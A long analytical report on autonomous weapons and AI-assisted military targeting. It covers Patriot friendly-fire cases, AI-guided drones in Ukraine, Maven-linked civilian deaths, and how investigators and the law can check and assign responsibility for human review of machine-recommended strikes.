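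Intercepting a ballistic missile is the easiest kind of autonomous attack to defend legally. The missile is a military object with nobody aboard, so distinction mostly depends on whether the radar track is a missile. Before switching to automatic mode, an officer can consider which missiles the enemy has, whether other aircraft are nearby and where wreckage would fall. He can weigh the harm from that wreckage against the harm the missile would do if it landed. Once a track appears, he has little time for any of this. If new information arrives after the Patriot fires, for instance because the supposed missile changes course, operators can abort the interceptor in flight.

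The Patriot's automatic mode was a poor fit for crowded airspace. Engineers had adapted its control logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and according to Hawley, the Army became complacent about it.

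Ukraine has begun to automate part of the same task with small interceptor drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that these interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. After locking on to a target, the software completes the attack. A possible next step is for interceptors to launch automatically when radar detects a raid.

### The Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft

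American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

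The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched the interceptor themselves, so the decision was formally human, but nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to supervise. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted signal had probably failed without the aircrew knowing.

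Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is seconds from its radar has a strong reason not to wait, and this crew's training had not prepared it to recognise a false alarm.

Well before the crew saw the track, people had also made the mistake of setting overly broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them simply by descending. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Their breadth was one cause of the deaths, and the crew could not have corrected it within a minute.

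According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that nobody had been negligent. This is compatible with the British board's findings, because the board listed the rules of engagement themselves among the causes.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor, but Hawley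 considers this unfair hindsight.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that operational tests had already shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach crew training. The general who commissioned the assessment described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

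The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, over 4,000 for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. The two mistaken attacks made up 18% of the American Patriots' engagements but only about one per 20,000 sorties, an error rate that might look excellent in a test.

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, better identification equipment, and more information about the airspace. The F/A-18 case supports giving them more control. In the Tornado case, though, the crew could already hold fire, and more control would have helped little without the missing information.

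### Drones that follow a target the pilot chose

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. To get around this, they use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if the link fails. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now do this routinely. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on small Ukrainian first-person-view drones to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

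A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chooses the target. He can check what he is attacking and look for civilians nearby, as far as the picture allows. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike that would have been impossible without the guidance. The target appeared to be a Russian tank.

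The pilot's judgment has little time to go out of date. In one Ukrainian model, software takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h, that takes 18 seconds. In that time a civilian car could pull alongside or a soldier could try to surrender, and a pilot who has lost the link can no longer call off the attack. Artillery crews accept a similar gap because they cannot recall a shell, but tracking software adds the risk that the weapon might switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

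*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the best-known hit rates. According to The Decoder's summary, terminal guidance raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. The study relied on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. The size of the gain depends on which pilots are used for comparison. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the rate without AI at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Compared with most units, the improvement would be closer to a doubling.

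More accurate guidance also reduces the number of drones that crash somewhere unintended, which is good for civilians. But it makes a pilot's mistake more deadly. If he marks a farmer's truck as a military one, a drone that hits 15% of the time will probably miss it, while one that hits 75% of the time will probably hit it.

Claims from those who make or buy the drones need more caution. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the model with the 500-metre takeover, made by The Fourth Law. The company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but no published hit rate comes close to supporting that. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That growth is plausible, but without a starting number it does not show how common such strikes are. In the ministry's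 tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone could pass this test without being able to tell whose vehicle it was following.

### Drones that search an area

The best-documented attack in this war by a drone that picked its own target took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation, which Hindustan Times summarises, found that Russian operators had sent about half a dozen small drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with a pilot. One drone's software selected a target there, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people.

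Investigators found small Nvidia computers in two of the drones. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. The code is better evidence that software chose the target than a missing antenna, because a drone flying to stored coordinates could also lack an antenna. The investigators were Ukrainian, and the claim about propane tanks is inferred from what the software had learned to recognise, but wreckage and readable code are still much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration.

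Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." The drone did make the final selection, but people chose the petrol station and the kinds of object it would attack. A petrol station in a city is normally civilian, and it becomes a military objective only if, for example, it fuels army vehicles. Before launch, the operators had to establish that the station was a military objective and consider who lived next door. The deaths resulted from a miss, which could also have happened with a pilot. However, a pilot watching the video might have seen people sheltering and turned away, and nobody could do that with this drone.

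Ukraine may be using area search on a much larger scale, with an American-made drone called the Hornet. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI "guidance and targeting". Sources disagree about what that phrase covers. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) said Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". But *Kijów demoluje logistykę Rosjan* (Forsal.pl, 2026) describes footage in which the software marks possible targets in green and the operator's chosen target in red, and the drone attacks by itself only after that choice. In this account,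 the operator has a satellite link and sees video until just before impact.

Crews may use both methods, or the software may have changed between the April footage and the later reports. A Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most of the drones fly pre-programmed routes without a pilot, but that claim is about navigation and doesn't settle who picks the target. The 10,000 launches are therefore good evidence that AI-equipped drones are in mass use, but they do little to show that people have stopped choosing what the drones hit.

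It matters legally whether the operator or the Hornet picks the target. An operator who picks it can check that a fuel truck is military and that no bus is beside it. If the Hornet picks, the operator must judge in advance every vehicle it might meet. The Hornet can fly more than 200 km, which would take more than two hours at 100 km/h, and traffic on a road can change completely in that time.

Earlier accounts found that few weapons, if any, were fully autonomous. The CSIS study found no system in Ukraine that handled everything from identification to strike. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote in June that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, although one developer said that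 both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely. The July strike shows that at least one side has since used it in an attack.

### What the software fails to recognise

A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that skilled pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. The Ukrainian drone maker quoted earlier likewise said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the camouflaged targets at the front. Snow can also cause errors if a model's training data included too little of it. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them to make them look less like the stored images.

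Software has more trouble recognizing distant targets because they fill only a few pixels. Better cameras would help, but they are expensive to put on expendable drones. Developers must also fit the model onto a processor small enough to leave the weight and power needed for the explosive.

Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration, percentages appeared above pictures of vehicles. These are the software's own confidence scores, and they do not measure how often it is right or how often it labels a civilian van as Russian armour. In December 2026 the military analyst Rob Lee said that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He still expects Russia to put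 AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027.

A drone that misses camouflaged tanks is less useful to the army using it, but doesn't necessarily harm anyone else. The army can respond by lowering the minimum score at which the drone attacks. As with Lavender's threshold, the drone would then find more real targets but also attack more things that only resemble them.

### The argument for autonomy within tight limits

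The law of war does not require a person to see the target at the moment of attack. Artillery crews fire at places they cannot see, and ships launch homing missiles at targets beyond the horizon. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and avoid excessive harm. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that attackers can do this before launch if the weapon's options are narrow enough.

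In a good case, the target would be military by its nature, nothing civilian in the area would resemble it, and the weapon would stop searching before the information was out of date. Harpy-type munitions, which ARI lists among older autonomous weapons, come fairly close to this when they search for air-defence radar signals, because few civilian objects emit anything similar.

Proportionality is harder to assess in advance, because a weapon that can recognise a radar cannot necessarily detect the apartment block next to it. Suppose a mobile radar could be in any of ten places, nine of them empty fields and the tenth beside a building where an attack would kill 40 people. If all ten are equally likely, the expected toll is four deaths, which a commander might consider acceptable. But he could reduce the toll to zero by excluding the tenth place from the search area. The duty to take precautions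 requires him to do so if feasible, and he can only do so if he has studied the whole area.

Jamming is the best military reason for autonomy, since a drone that needs a pilot may be useless without a radio link. ARI accepts this but notes that losing contact also removes the person who could stop a mistake. It also argues that machine learning is less predictable than the fixed rules in older systems like the Patriot, because its errors depend on how far conditions differ from the training data. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, may do badly over Russia. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision, with an exemption for urgent defence, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

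Even sensible limits may not last through a long war. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has more reason than most to welcome these weapons, yet he told an interviewer that "humanity is losing control", according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. A commander short of pilots benefits each time he widens the search area or lets a drone search for longer, while civilians bear much of the added risk.

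### The argument against letting machines select people

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, even if states permit some that target objects. One argument for the ban is that a camera may not show whether a person is a lawful target. A tank is military wherever it is, and its shape helps to identify it, but a person's legal status depends on things such as his role in an armed group or whether he is taking part in the fighting at that moment. A soldier who is badly wounded or trying to surrender still looks like a soldier, although attacking him is illegal. Russian soldiers have been able to surrender to Ukrainian drones because the pilots saw and understood their gestures. Varenikova reports that some AI systems can already single out enemy soldiers.

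There is also the moral objection that when a machine selects a person to kill, nobody has considered whether he in particular should die. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each man in it either, which weakens the objection. But the gunner has judged that enemy soldiers hold the trench, while someone who releases a drone to look for human figures across several square kilometres has made no comparable judgment about the people it will find.

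Supporters reply that software does not panic or seek revenge, and that a drone can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. A remotely piloted drone shares much of this advantage over a soldier in a trench, since its pilot is usually some distance from the target. Where the radio link works, an army can keep a person in charge of the decision and still avoid much of the danger that makes soldiers shoot too soon.

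The evidence problem also applies to vehicles. Tank crews may try to surrender too, and many military vehicles do not look military. The photograph above Axe's article shows a Hornet about to strike a Russian van, whose shape is little evidence of who is inside. A rule that protected only people on foot would still let software decide whether to attack that van.

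## Checking after a strike whether people decided

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about the Minab school in March 2026, "Did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" An official could truthfully answer yes if an officer had clicked a button. To find out whether the officer also made a judgment, an investigator needs records from before the attack and some way of testing reviewers. There is more to examine after a strike that someone approved on a screen than after an attack by an autonomous weapon, where the records that matter are those of the limits people set before launch.

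### What the reviewer saw, and for how long

An investigator would start by reconstructing the reviewer's screen at the moment of approval, including the images and reports in the file, their dates, the software's score and the model version. A copy of the file made after the strike may contain corrections that the reviewer never saw. An access log shows which items the reviewer opened, but not whether the reviewer read them. The software may also have left relevant information out of the file, so the investigator must search the army's other records, as they stood that day, for evidence against the strike.

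The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, has published one officer's proposal for such records. In the officer's example, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a coalition partner's software has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. The operator would read out the recommendation, the score, the model's identifier and any warning about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. A review afterwards would name the model and list what people had checked.

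That would give an investigator far more information than a signature, though after a hundred strikes the acknowledgements could become as automatic as a click. The article suggests asking the legal officer whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". This may be more useful, because a proper answer has to identify that evidence.

Logs can also show how long the file was open. Average times can mislead, because an officer who approves 90 targets in 20 seconds each and spends two hours on each of ten others averages just over 12 minutes. The investigator needs the time for the target in question and the spread of times for the rest. Even these can be misread, since the officer may have needed little time because he studied the site last week, or may have left the file open while he did something else. It helps to compare the time spent with the difficulty of the target.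 A careful reviewer should slow down when sources conflict or the target is in a residential street, and if he took 20 seconds over those targets too, he probably missed what made them difficult.

### How often reviewers refused, and what happened next

A low refusal rate may mean that people rubber-stamped the recommendations, but it may equally mean that the recommendations were good. People often treat it as proof of rubber-stamping. A hypothetical comparison of two units illustrates the problem.

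| Per 1,000 recommendations | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 18 | 16 |
| Sound recommendations refused | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 2 | 184 |

The rate at which reviewers refuse targets doesn't show how well they check them. Suppose Unit A has good software and alert reviewers, while Unit B has bad software and reviewers who catch one error in twelve. Their refusal rates could be identical even though Unit B approves 92 times as many wrong targets. A high rate would be just as ambiguous, since it could result from poor software or from reviewers who refuse anything unfamiliar. Once commanders learn that inquiries look at the rate, they can also raise it by having staff refuse a few weak targets that nobody wanted to attack.

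The investigator should also follow each refused target for some weeks. If Unit B's staff resubmit 12 of the 20 refused targets and another officer approves all 12, nine of them without new evidence, then only 11 refusals either stood or were reversed for a good reason. Resubmission can be legitimate, because a new photograph may resolve the doubt that led to the refusal. The dates and contents of both versions of the file should show whether it did. Some refusals are never recorded, as when an analyst tells a colleague to drop a target before anyone enters it in the system, and interviews may be the only way to find them.

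### Planted errors

The most direct test is to slip files with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. In a similar test at American airports, undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in 2015. Passenger numbers and queue times would not have shown this failure.

Investigators can also use the results to estimate how many real errors reviewers approved. Suppose that reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and that an investigation finds they also correctly refused 18 targets that were not planted. If the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones, those 18 are roughly 60% of the real errors, so there were about 30 and the reviewers approved about 12. Software engineers have estimated undiscovered bugs this way since the 1970s.

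Planted errors include only the kinds of mistake that testers have thought of, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, so the results may not show how often people catch other kinds. Small tests are also imprecise. Catching six of ten planted errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

Planting too many errors can also make the test misleading, because people search better when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A unit that does well in a week full of planted errors may do much worse in an ordinary week. Testers would therefore have to spread the errors thinly over months. Someone outside the unit would also have to make sure that no planted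 target ever reached a weapon.

Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to have released refusal rates or results of such tests for its AI targeting systems. Outsiders have had to work from individual strikes and counts of the dead.

### The strike near Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

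Seven years later, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, drew attention to Maven's part in the attack. Citing Katrina Manson's history of Maven, it reported that Maven had detected the vehicle after the military's human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

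The software may have made no mistake. Maven detected a vehicle that was there, but this did not show whether the people inside were a threat, which the commander still had to decide. If nobody had noticed the men, they would probably have got home, so the AI may have contributed to their deaths even if it worked as intended. An inquiry that looked only for a malfunction would miss this.

The commander may have had to decide quickly, because a vehicle near a raid could be bringing enemy fighters. He or others could still say afterward what he knew about the vehicle besides its position, whether he knew software had found it, and whether anyone watched it before the helicopters fired.

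### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The investigation also compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The strike and death counts below are Airwars' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is calculated from these counts by division.

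| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also changed, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four.

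American policy changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the new directive had made "a huge difference". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without Maven.

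Trump changed the rules nine months before Maven arrived, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two changes. The "before" period includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be fairer, but it would leave very few strikes to count. Comparing strikes in which Maven found the target with strikes in which it did not would be far better, but the Pentagon rarely discloses whether Maven found the target.

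Maven might also have caused deaths by increasing the number of strikes. It was meant to find more targets faster, and Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's view that the rise in strikes is consistent with that. If Maven did increase strikes, adjusting for their number would remove part of its effect on deaths. But according to Manson, the early models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had first trained them on drone footage from there, but it is unclear how many targets they contributed.

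The death counts have also changed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (February 2020) gave Airwars' estimate as 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007. US Africa Command's official count in 2020 was two. The two periods in the table now have a combined minimum of 104, so Airwars must have added or reclassified deaths since then. Hiiraan Online carried a warning that Airwars may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The warning concerned 2023, when alleged strikes outnumbered declared ones for the first time in over a decade, so misattribution is a smaller concern for 2015 to 2019.

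The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Maven made strikes deadlier. It is more useful as a response to the claim that AI has already made targeting safer for civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somalia figures show no such effect.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One strike in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify that night's targets.

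The military acknowledged the death in stages. A December 2024 report on strikes in Iraq and Syria found that two civilians had "more likely than not" died, but did not specify where. In January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a two-line letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family. In a report that July, the Pentagon confirmed the death of one man and said that officials had contacted his family. Al-Rawi's brother says the family received no compensation from the United States.

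Officials have not accepted that AI was involved. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody recorded whether AI was used, but the first would then offer no reassurance, because an inquiry would find no indication of AI either way.

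Jessica Dorsey, whose work on targeting appears in the first section, draws a stronger conclusion in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). She says the answer implies that the military isn't keeping records of its targeting assessments. Less alarmingly, the file may exist without noting which software contributed, or the spokesperson may not have had access to it. The military told the same newspaper that it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate, so somebody must have had records to examine.

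One of those records should show what the missile was aimed at. Central Command said it had struck command centres, rockets and storage sites, and a parked car is none of these. Its forces may have chosen the car separately, or the car may have been next to a listed target. If software flagged the car, the case resembles Barisha. If the car was hit because it was near a listed target, the collateral damage estimate matters more than Maven.

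It is not entirely certain that Al-Rawi was a civilian. Most sources in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* file on the strike called him one, but one post listed him among a militia brigade's dead. The US military's acceptance that he was a civilian is stronger evidence, because the military had a reason to say otherwise. He is best described as a civilian whom the United States admits killing. An American official said that AI had helped find targets for the operation, but it is not known whether it helped find the target of this strike.

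Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none has examined the technology used to select the target. It also reports that by 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was putting a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence. If officers copied that label into the target file and then into the strike record, a spokesperson could say within minutes whether a strike had relied on such intelligence.

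### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon built a system for learning from civilian deaths. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a bomber. That December, The New York Times published a study of the Pentagon's casualty files. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, responded in August 2022 with the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan called for placing specialists in the military commands, common procedures for investigating harm, and measures to counter misidentification and confirmation bias. It also called for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and teach the lessons. In December 2023, a Pentagon instruction turned much of the plan into standing policy.

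The Trump administration cut the programme back. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon intended to close both the Center and the office that set civilian-harm policy. Congress had written the Center into law, which made it hard to abolish but did not stop officials from reducing its staff and influence. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, as the Minab case showed.

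The remaining checks work unevenly. In August 2026 the Pentagon delivered an annual report that Congress requires. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes what the Pentagon conceded in it about the 2025 bombing of Yemen. The toll from those two strikes is among the largest that the United States has recently acknowledged, so officials can still reach conclusions that embarrass them. Yet Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that the command's strikes in Somalia have reached a record. The earlier comparison of Somali strikes depended mostly on local reports and would be harder to check against official figures today.

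In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticizes the lack of any rule obliging the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. A general pause could be dangerous while an enemy is firing missiles. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. After Minab, for example, Central Command could have suspended strikes on every fixed target whose file relied on an equally old database entry until someone had looked at a recent image.

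### Who answers for an error

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible, because nobody has to prove what a particular officer was thinking. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for breaches, and customary law has a similar rule. A state cannot excuse a failure to verify a target by blaming its software, since it chose to rely on that software. But if people took every feasible precaution and were still mistaken, the state may legally owe the victims nothing.

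Suppliers are better protected, at least in the United States. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability, while the companies paid nothing.

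The supplier can also be hard to identify. Bureau of AI's incident register entry *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* names Palantir as the developer, but Shabibi notes that several defence contractors worked on Maven's algorithms. A company that concealed a known defect would have a weaker legal defence than one that supplied what the government ordered, but a plaintiff would need the company's test results to prove the concealment.

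An analyst is responsible for his own work. If he knowingly puts false information in a file, or ignores a photograph of children in a playground, a commander's later approval does not excuse him. But he may have had no power over the final decision, and may not have known that anyone would use his list for an attack. American military law can punish neglect of duty even when the conduct falls far short of a war crime. Armies often treat mistakes more leniently than that. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime.

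The commander who approves a strike is responsible for that decision. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, he must also prevent breaches by his subordinates, and he can be at fault if he had information that should have alerted him and did nothing. A commander who learns that his reviewers approve every target after checking only the target's sex cannot rely on their signatures. However, this doctrine covers only breaches by people under his command, and software is not a subordinate that can commit a crime. If each reviewer was honestly mistaken, a prosecutor has to look at what the commander himself did, such as approving the procedure or setting the quota.

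### Knowledge, recklessness and a list of names

Carelessness is not enough for the crime of attacking civilians. As the Minab case showed, courts differ on whether recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is enough. The International Criminal Court usually requires more, namely that the person meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty.

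A scored list makes it difficult to apply a legal test that requires knowledge. Suppose a commander approves attacks on 1,000 people, knowing that one in ten is not a fighter. He believes that any one person on the list is probably a fighter. A prosecutor who charges him over a single death can prove that he accepted a 10% risk of error, which might be recklessness but isn't knowledge. For the whole list, however, he is practically certain that his forces will attack about 100 people who are not fighters.

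The prosecutor could argue that approving the list was the criminal act. The defence would answer that any commander of a long bombing campaign knows some strikes will hit the wrong people, and that the law does not treat him as a criminal for this alone. That argument is reasonable if the errors are those that remain after proper checks. It is much weaker if somebody could have found half of them by reading the files, because the commander then chose to run a risk he could have reduced. The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the error rate and knew that nobody was checking. The minutes of the meeting where he approved the list might be more important evidence of this than anything in the software.

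### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it may be unfair to blame its maker or user for the result, and that the machine cannot take the blame either. For decision-support software, the argument is weaker than it first appears, because an officer can check an output without having predicted it and can refuse to act on one he cannot check. People can also be responsible for using a machine whose behaviour they knew they could not predict.

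Even before AI, criminal law had a gap in liability for honest mistakes. That gap applied to the Kunduz strike, where no learning system chose the target. AI may widen it. An officer can more plausibly say that he saw no substantial risk if he believes that the software has already compared several sources and his superiors tell him that it is 90% accurate. Responsibility also spreads over more people, since an engineer chooses the features, a senior officer sets the threshold, and a reviewer relies on both. Their combined errors can kill a family even if each error is small and not a crime.

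Most of the duties remain, though, and someone still had to verify the target, judge the expected harm and stop the attack if the facts changed. When people say that nobody is responsible, they often mean that poor records make it hard to find out who failed. In the case of Al-Rawi's death, for example, no law prevents an investigator from asking who chose the car, but the military says it can't tell whether software was involved.

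A missing log usually helps an officer on trial, because a criminal court must presume that he is innocent, but it can hurt a state defending itself against a claim. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that Britain could rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the place where the proof would be. The case was about territory, so a victim's lawyer would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to a military's own computers. If a court agreed, a state that kept no record of how it chose a target would find it harder to defend itself by saying that a human had checked the target.

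## Rules on who must decide

An investigator who has every log from a strike still needs a standard for judging the human review. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires people to verify targets and weigh civilian harm but does not mention software. Governments have since adopted policies that call for human judgment, control or responsibility when forces use AI. Most of these policies do not define the key adjective, such as "appropriate", that describes the human role they require. Some apply only to weapons, so they give little guidance to an officer who approves targets from a list.

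### The wording of the main standards

The most often cited American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government called the word flexible and said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. In the American view, human judgment does not require manual control, and people can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

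The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some supervised defences against incoming attacks. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and is normally exempt from this review, even if its software finds and prioritises the possible targets. It is doubtful that the directive covers Maven, because Maven is not itself a missile or a drone. If it does, a human selection seems to be enough, even if the operator gave it little thought.

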